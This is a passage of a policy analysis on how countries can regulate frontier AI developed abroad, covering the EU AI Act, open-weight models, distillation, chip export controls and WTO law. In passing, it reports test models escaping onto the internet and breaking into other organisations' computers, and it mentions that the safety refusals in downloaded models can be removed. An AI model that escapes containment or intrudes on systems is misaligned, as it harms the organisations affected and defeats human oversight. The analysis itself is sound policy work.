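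Japan could reduce this problem by regulating the developer as well as the model. A company that sold any frontier model in Japan would have to report serious incidents involving all its models, including unreleased ones. Japan would then have grounds to act, because the company's Japanese revenue would be at risk. Japan would still depend on the company or a whistleblower to learn what had happened in Toronto.

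### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

The European Union has come closest to testing how far a market-based law covers AI that a company keeps in-house. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats other internal uses as placing the model on the market.

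An American developer with an office in Dublin might use one unreleased model to handle support requests from European customers, rank applicants for jobs in Dublin and, in San Francisco, write training code for the model's successor. The support work may be essential to a service, and ranking applicants affects people's rights, so on the Commission's reading either use could bring the model under the Act. It is much less clear whether writing the training code would, although using AI to build more powerful AI is among the internal uses that most worry safety researchers.

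Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in three steps that the EU AI Act covers AI kept in-house. A company that wants a model to do useful work connects it to tools and data, which turns it into what the Act calls an AI system. The Act covers systems that a developer puts into service "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

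Two exceptions could apply. Article 2(8) is the general exemption for work on a model before its release or first use. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads "scientific" narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than product development. On this reading, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how deception arises would be exempt, but using a powerful model to build the next commercial product would not.

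Pistillo's argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on a recital rather than an article. The phrase "in the Union" is another obstacle, because if only staff in San Francisco use the model, the developer can argue that neither the system nor its output is used in Europe. The European Commission also acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

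### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

This legal question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, says the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

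Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has the power to investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it a stretch to say that a developer puts a model into service when the model escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

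The Commission also argues, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. This works well for a model that its developer later sells in Europe, because the AI Office can then ask how the developer handled it during testing, but less well for a model that never goes on sale. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the company's incident was a research model meant only for internal use.

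Scannell's reading fits the Act's structure better, at least for that model. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and saw no clear consensus about models still in testing. The laboratory comparison explains why Europe would want authority over an escaped model, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models start to apply when a model is offered in Europe, not when it has an effect there. Legislators could settle the matter by requiring any developer that sells in the EU to contain its models during testing.

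OpenAI has not treated every incident of this kind as outside the Act. In September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report about its agents' misuse of an Austrian website (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, roughly "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). But Soares reports that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required for an earlier testing accident in May. A company may file a report to stay on good terms with a regulator without accepting that the law requires it.

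The inquiry has been slow. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open only in December or January, though the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. On that timeline, any finding would come at least half a year after the breach. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

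A developer's home government can move much faster. In June 2026 the American government ordered two Anthropic models offline worldwide, three days after the public release of one of them, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The government cited a reported way around the model's safeguards. It could stop the models everywhere because the company's staff and managers were within its reach.

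If the Commission finds a breach, a recall would achieve little against a model that nobody in Europe can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and switched to another. A fine would be harder to avoid, because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover. The Commission could also use the talks that normally come before an order under article 93, where, as Cornelißen explains, a developer can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. A commitment to cut off internet access during dangerous tests would also protect people outside Europe.

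### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that it was about twice as long in cybersecurity.

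These gaps limit what rules for closed models can achieve alone. Suppose a country with strict rules delays a closed model for six months because the model could help someone attack a power grid. If nobody restrains open developers, one may publish a model with similar capabilities at about the time the delay ends. The delay is useful if power companies use it to repair their software, but it can't keep the capability from spreading for long.

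If a developer in a country with lax rules uploads a frontier model to a public website, the EU has immediate grounds to act, because the European Commission treats first uploading a model for download in the EU as placing it on the market. The developer counts as the provider, even if another company runs the website. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk.

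Collecting a fine is harder, because a developer that gives its model away and has no European assets is in much the same position as Clearview. A fine may discourage the developer from releasing another model, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

Under a market ban, the EU could order websites to stop offering an open model's files and cloud companies to stop running them. Most businesses would obey, and because the largest open models need expensive chips, many other users would lose the easiest way to run them. A criminal group with its own chips, or an account with a cloud company outside the EU, could keep using the model. A ban therefore protects people better against misuse by amateurs than against well-equipped attackers.

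The EU's rules are also weak against people who change a model after downloading it. Under an indicative threshold, the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Removing the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, so someone who does this and reposts the files would usually fall below the threshold. The Commission can still argue that a smaller change made the model significantly riskier, but by then the altered copy is in circulation too.

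The most useful time to act is before the upload, and usually only the developer's country can act then. Minimum standards would oblige that country to act if it had joined the agreement. The tests in the Annex should be stricter for open releases, because a developer can repair a closed model after an accident but can't repair other people's copies. Examiners could test a model before release by trying to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would afterwards. If the developer's country stayed outside the agreement, members could offer it chips or market access in return for joining, but they couldn't stop the upload themselves.

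National treatment has a smaller role. It would prevent a member from banning another member's open models while letting its own companies publish equally capable ones.

### Models that learn from other models

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. A company can send the stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers, without needing to steal the weights. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper versions, and the technique is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

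On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

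Both accounts come from people with an interest in the answer, and neither settles how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation. The importance of distillation for safety is clearer. A company that copies a model's skill at biology can choose which answers to train on and leave out the refusals. The copy may also lack tests and safeguards that took the original developer months. If the company then publishes the weights, a capability that was regulated in a closed model becomes available in an open model that isn't.

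When a customer breaks its contract, the American developer can act first and close the account within minutes of noticing. But someone copying the model can spread their questions over many accounts under different names, and an American company would struggle to enforce its terms in a Chinese court. The American government could restrict the named companies' access to chips and cloud services on national security grounds, but that could take days or months and would not erase what their models had already learned.

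Other countries can act when someone offers them the copy. Under Japan's clause, the copied model would have to pass the same tests as the original, and the examiners would not need to know how it had acquired its skills, which is the main advantage of a rule about the finished product. Japan would do better to rely on the model's test results than on a computation threshold, which could exempt the copy because learning from good answers can take much less computation than learning the same skill from scratch.

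An agreement on minimum standards could require developers to verify large customers, watch for patterns that suggest copying, and warn one another about suspicious accounts. Security rules that only protect weights would not prevent this copying, because copiers get the model's answers through the ordinary paid service. The requirements would need limits, since a university that sends a model a million questions may be testing its safety. National treatment would add almost nothing, because a country could let its own companies distil foreign models as long as it let everyone else do so too.

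### Reach through chips

A country can also reach foreign developers through what they buy. The United States does this through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese factory that uses certain American software or equipment to make an AI chip may need an American licence to send the chip to China, even if the chip never passes through the United States. A chipmaker that ignored the rule would risk losing the tools it needs to stay in business.

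The rule has worked quickly against a single company. After the United States extended it in 2020 to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. But the rule has not stopped every chip. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip in one of Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei was still under restrictions.

The US government has repeatedly changed the details. It extended the rule to advanced AI chips for China in 2022 and tightened it in 2023. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and a few months later it agreed to let sales resume. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. The main gap is still rented computing, which the House of Representatives' remote access bill would bring under export law.

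Chip licences could carry safety conditions, because they already carry others. The January 2026 policy required independent testing of the chips and security procedures at the buyer. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 went further and set security standards for foreign data centres that wanted large numbers of American chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, just before most of it was due to take effect. Both sets of conditions covered who could use the chips and how well the buyer protected them, but neither required tests of what a model could do.

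A safety condition might require a data centre in Malaysia to register large training runs, admit inspectors, and refuse customers whose models had not passed an agreed test. The legal ground would be national security, which fits tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks better than tests for general product safety. The condition could apply to new chips from the next licence. For chips already in Malaysia, the United States could threaten to withhold replacements and software support, but that threat would have little effect on an owner who needed neither.

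Control over chips would help most with internal deployment abroad, since a developer needs computing power even if it sells nothing. It is less useful against distillation, which can reduce the computing power needed to copy a model, and against open weights that are already in circulation. Its effectiveness also depends on whether the chips have a good substitute. Huawei makes its own AI chips, and a Chinese developer that could do without American technology would no longer need to meet American conditions.

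The table compares the approaches, with reach through sales and reach through chips on separate rows:

| | Kept in-house | Released openly | Copied by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National treatment** | Weak: only the developer's own country can act, if it has a law | Weak: prevents unequal bans but requires no tests | Very weak: each country's own law decides |
| **Minimum standards** | Strong among members, from the start of training | Strong before release if the developer's country has joined | Fair: members' developers must watch for copying |
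| **Reach through sales** | Weak, unless the law covers a seller's unreleased models | Fair against businesses and hosts, weak against copies | Good when someone sells the copy, weak before that |
| **Reach through chips** | Fairly strong where developers need controlled chips | Fair before training, very weak after release | Weak to fair: copying needs less computing power |

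## Consent, cost and retaliation

A safety rule can stop governments from undercutting one another and still bind people who had no say in it. It can also cost some countries more than they gain, or lead other countries to impose tariffs on the country that adopts it.

### Consent under pressure

India and Brazil legally consented to TRIPS by signing it, although Brazil had faced American tariffs and India feared isolation. When the World Trade Organization began in 1995, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the older trade agreement it replaced. A country that refused TRIPS would therefore have lost trade rights it already had in the world's two largest markets.

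One way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask whether a country that refuses ends up worse off than before. By that test, easier textile exports in return for drug patents are an offer, and tariffs on goods that Brazil was already selling are a threat. TRIPS involved both, which is why its supporters and critics can disagree about whether it was a bargain or coercion.

An AI agreement could use offers or threats to get countries to adopt its rules. If its members offered Kenya computing power that it couldn't otherwise rent, in return for a law on incident reports, Kenya could refuse and be no worse off. If they threatened to cut off chips and cloud services that Kenyan businesses already used, Kenya would have little choice. Threats are easier to justify against a country whose developers endanger its neighbours, just as a port can justify turning away an unsafe tanker. They are much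 harder to justify against a country with no frontier developer and no large data centre.

### Laws made without a vote

Japan's GDPR-style clause would determine which tests a Toronto developer had to run, even though people in Toronto don't vote for Japan's parliament. The usual defence is that a country may set conditions for its own market. Japanese residents bear the risk of using the model and can vote out the politicians who made the rule, and the developer can avoid the rule by selling elsewhere.

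*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article that defends the Act, says critics often question Europe's right to impose rules for technologies in which it isn't commercially competitive. The complaint is weak when a rule covers products sold in Europe, since a country without a car industry can still require working brakes on the cars sold there. It is stronger when a rule covers what a foreign company does in its home country.

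The EU tested the limits of this defence with airlines. From 2012 it required airlines that used its airports to hold carbon permits for the whole flight, so a plane from San Francisco to Paris needed permits for fuel it burned over Nevada. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the rule because the airlines chose to land in Europe. China held up orders for Airbus planes, and Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. Before the end of 2012, the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights to and from other continents while governments negotiated a worldwide scheme.

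The court's reasoning would justify too much. If choosing to enter a market were enough to justify rules on conduct abroad, Japan could make a Canadian developer pay its cleaners in Toronto Japanese wages. A better criterion is whether the conduct abroad endangers people in the country that makes the rule. Requirements to test the trained model easily meet it, and so do requirements to report accidents in other countries, because the same fault could appear in Japan. The EU's attempt to apply its copyright policy to training in Osaka is harder to defend, because the copying doesn't make the model more dangerous in Paris and Japan's legislature has chosen to allow it.

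A model that a San Francisco company uses only internally is the hardest case, because there is no sale and the market defence doesn't apply. The EU could instead rely on the harm, as American courts have done since 1945 when foreign cartels deliberately affected American trade. This would justify European action if an escaped model broke into a European hospital's computer systems. But if any possible effect were enough, every government could regulate every developer, so the principle needs a limit, such as serious and foreseeable harm.

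The United States also makes rules for people who can't vote in its elections. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a new licence rule for advanced American chips that covers data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule aims to stop China and other rivals from using the chips remotely.

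### Who paid for drug patents

In 1997 South Africa changed its medicines law to let the health minister import patented drugs from countries where the manufacturers sold them more cheaply. By 2000 more than four million South Africans had HIV, and a year's treatment cost over $10,000 at the prices companies charged in rich countries. About 40 drug companies sued in 1998, arguing among other things that the law broke TRIPS. The American government put South Africa on a watch list and withheld some tariff preferences. It relented in 1999, after AIDS activists disrupted Vice President Al Gore's campaign events.

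In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug treatment to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year. It could make the drugs because India did not yet grant patents on medicines. When the South African case came to trial in March, a patients' group, the Treatment Action Campaign, joined it and drew worldwide attention. The companies withdrew in April.

In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and the American government threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic. This made it harder for rich countries to deny poor ones the same power. On 14 November, WTO members meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health. The Doha Declaration confirmed that each government could license other manufacturers to make a patented drug, choose the grounds for doing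 so, and decide what counted as a national emergency.

It also let the least-developed countries put off drug patents until 2016, and members later extended this to 2033. Members have extended these countries' general deadline three times, from 2006 to 2013, then to 2021 and now to 2034. Negotiators had expected the poorest countries to need about a decade to catch up, but the general extensions have so far added 28 years.

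Even after the declaration, a country without drug factories gained nothing from its right to license a manufacturer, because TRIPS required licensed factories elsewhere to produce mainly for their home market. The 2003 waiver was meant to help, but its procedure was slow. Rwanda told the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted to import HIV drugs from the Canadian company Apotex, and the first shipment left in September 2008. Hardly any country has used the procedure since.

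### What countries that only use AI would need

Most countries use frontier AI without building it. Safety rules could threaten their access to cheap models, just as patents did with cheap drugs. A clinic in Zambia that can't afford an American subscription may rely on an open-weight model, and strict tests for open releases could delay or stop the next one. Zambians would also be safer from misuse of the model, but they would have had little influence over how rule-makers weighed that benefit against their loss.

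The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) gives a rough idea of what is at stake. In its simulations, AI adds 18.1 percentage points to low-income economies' trade growth by 2040 if every region adopts it and productivity rises quickly, compared with 6.5 points if adoption is uneven and productivity rises slowly. Access to AI explains only part of the gap, because the scenarios also assume different productivity gains from AI.

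Rwanda's experience suggests that a right to test models would be worth little without examiners to do the testing. An agreement could include a clause such as:

> Any party whose residents use a frontier model may see the results of the model's required tests. It may also ask an accredited laboratory to test the model in local languages and conditions, at the developer's expense.

Under this clause, Zambia wouldn't have to build its own laboratory. It could ask examiners in Nairobi or London to test whether a model gave dangerous medical advice in Bemba, which the original testers probably hadn't tried. Zambian engineers could work at the examiners' laboratory and take the skills home. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise €20 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion, enough to pay for many such tests.

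Developers would want limits on these requests, since a hostile government could use them to study a model's weaknesses. The laboratory could withhold details that would help an attacker and still tell Zambia whether the model had passed. The ozone fund is a good precedent for the payment, because through it rich countries paid poorer ones to help with a danger the rich had mostly created.

### American pressure on European digital rules

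In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the EU insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, after the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online content.

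The threats continued in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the EU would act quickly and firmly to protect its right to regulate. Foo (2026), in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, reported on 21 July that 25 members of Congress had asked for trade investigations.

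Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest online platforms. WGAU's *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that Trump announced an investigation the next day and predicted "a substantial TARIFF". He relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the American government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The United States had used the same section against Brazil in 1988 over drug patents.

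Section 301 tariffs usually fall on companies that have nothing to do with the dispute. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (roughly, "Trump threatens the EU with huge retaliatory tariffs: why Section 301 again?"; 冯, 2026) quotes a trade consultant who expects European exporters outside technology to suffer most. A French winemaker has no influence over how Google ranks search results, but may lose American customers because of a dispute over it, and can complain to the French government.

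In October, Penfrat (2026) quoted a POLITICO report that the United States would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. Not every new tariff is about technology. In November, the United States proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including China and the EU (Stan, 2026). USTR (2026) based the findings behind these tariffs on excess manufacturing capacity.

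The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is a law that allows it to retaliate against economic pressure by restricting trade in goods and services. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* explains that a majority of member governments must first agree that another country is coercing the EU, and that political hesitation blocks the law's use at this stage. The paper proposes that the Commission make this finding while member governments keep control of the response. This would help most when governments agree about the facts but don't want to be seen accusing Washington.

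### What Trump opposed on 19 November

Reports differ on what Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist regulation" instead. The first wording would cover California's law and the EU's, while the second could be limited to an international body or treaty.

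"Globalist" fits Trump's earlier remarks better. In September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). A week later he and the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of AI. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him praising the companies' "self-policing". In either version, the Shenzhen speech makes a binding agreement unlikely while he is president, but it doesn't threaten tariffs over AI safety laws.

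### Whether the pressure has worked

American pressure has changed digital taxes. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The exemption for American groups from parts of the global minimum tax also followed a threat of retaliation.

There is much less evidence that American pressure has changed rules for frontier AI. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code anyway that July. European companies had also lobbied for the delay to the high-risk rules, and the delay did not change the AI Office's powers over frontier models. The office sent its first formal requests a month after Trump announced the Section 301 investigation.

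Enforcement is harder to judge, because outsiders can't easily tell when a regulator has decided against a fine. Supramundane Agency's *Digital sovereignty can't be bargained away* (2025) mentions a leaked memo suggesting that Brussels might relax its enforcement of technology rules in return for lower tariffs. The Google fine a year later shows that the EU had not given up enforcement altogether. The AI Office has moved slowly on OpenAI and Anthropic, but its small staff and doubts about its legal powers would explain that even without American pressure. A large fine on an American AI developer would be the first clear test.

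In the two-country game, a little retaliation could be enough to make a government drop its rule. With a lax neighbour, a country that applied its rules to every model on its market got a payoff of 1.5 from being strict and 1 from being lax. It would do better to drop the rule if the neighbour's tariffs lowered its payoff by more than half a point. Concessions may not end the pressure. The EU narrowed its laws on human rights and the environment in supply chains after businesses complained, but the United States said this didn't go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

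### AI safety rules under WTO law

A government that objected to an AI safety rule could also take the dispute to the WTO. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, finds the EU's AI Act difficult to evaluate under WTO agreements, which aren't suited to the technology. The first difficulty is deciding which agreement applies. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers physical products, such as a robot with a model inside. A model that customers use online probably comes under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

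| | Robot with a model inside (TBT) | Model used online (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal treatment with domestic rivals** | Always required | Required for services the country has listed |
| **Limit on strictness** | No more restrictive than necessary for a legitimate aim | Necessity matters mainly when a country relies on an exception |
| **Role of international standards** | A rule that follows one is presumed to be necessary | Judges take them into account |

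Many rich countries included computer services in their GATS commitments in the 1990s. Nobody had frontier models in mind then, but these countries would probably owe foreign developers equal treatment. Both agreements accept safety as a reason to regulate. A country that broke its GATS commitments could still rely on exceptions for public order and for human life and health. A requirement to test whether models help with biological weapons should be easy to defend on those grounds.

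Equal treatment would limit how a country wrote the test. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, but not menthol. Indonesia made most of the clove cigarettes, and American companies made most of the menthol ones. The WTO's judges ruled in 2012 that this was discrimination, because menthol also made smoking attractive to young people. An AI law would have the same problem if it exempted open-weight models that came mostly from the country's own companies and were as dangerous as the closed foreign models that had to be tested.

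A complainant could also argue that a less restrictive rule would protect people just as well. If Canadian examiners had already run the same test to the same standard, Japan would struggle to justify spending three months repeating it. Japan could defend a shorter check to confirm that the Canadian result was genuine.

International standards offer the best protection under the TBT agreement, but they can also be used against a regulator. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for a species caught mainly in European waters. Peru challenged the rule, citing an international food standard that allowed other species to be sold under the name with a label of origin, and won in 2002. If governments agreed on a weak international test for AI models, a country with a stricter one might have to show that the weak test was ineffective or inappropriate for the country's aims.

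The body that writes the standard also matters. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the judges refused to recognise a standard from a group that countries could join only by invitation. A test written by ten governments' institutes, or by an authority that the leading developers set up, might fail for the same reason. ISO is an open body, but its existing AI standards mostly cover how organisations should manage risks, and don't cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

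The closest precedent for rules about conduct abroad is a US ban from the 1990s on shrimp from countries that didn't require their fishing boats to use nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. In 1998, World Trade Organization judges accepted that the United States had an interest in turtles that migrated through its waters. They still ruled against the ban, partly because it shut out shrimp caught with the right nets if the boat came from an uncertified country, and partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The United States made the rule more flexible, opened talks with the countries it had neglected, and won a second case in 2001.

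This is a serious problem for the plan by Trager and colleagues to certify countries and ban AI products from the rest. A careful developer in uncertified Malaysia would be shut out, like a fishing boat with the right nets. The members could let it sell a model that had passed the agreed tests in another country. This would make the ban easier to defend, but it would weaken the pressure on Malaysia to hire its own examiners.

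These legal limits would matter most in disputes between countries that still accept WTO rulings. The United States has other ways to object to a European AI rule, and WTO law has done little to restrain them. In 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on China under Section 301 broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, and kept the tariffs.
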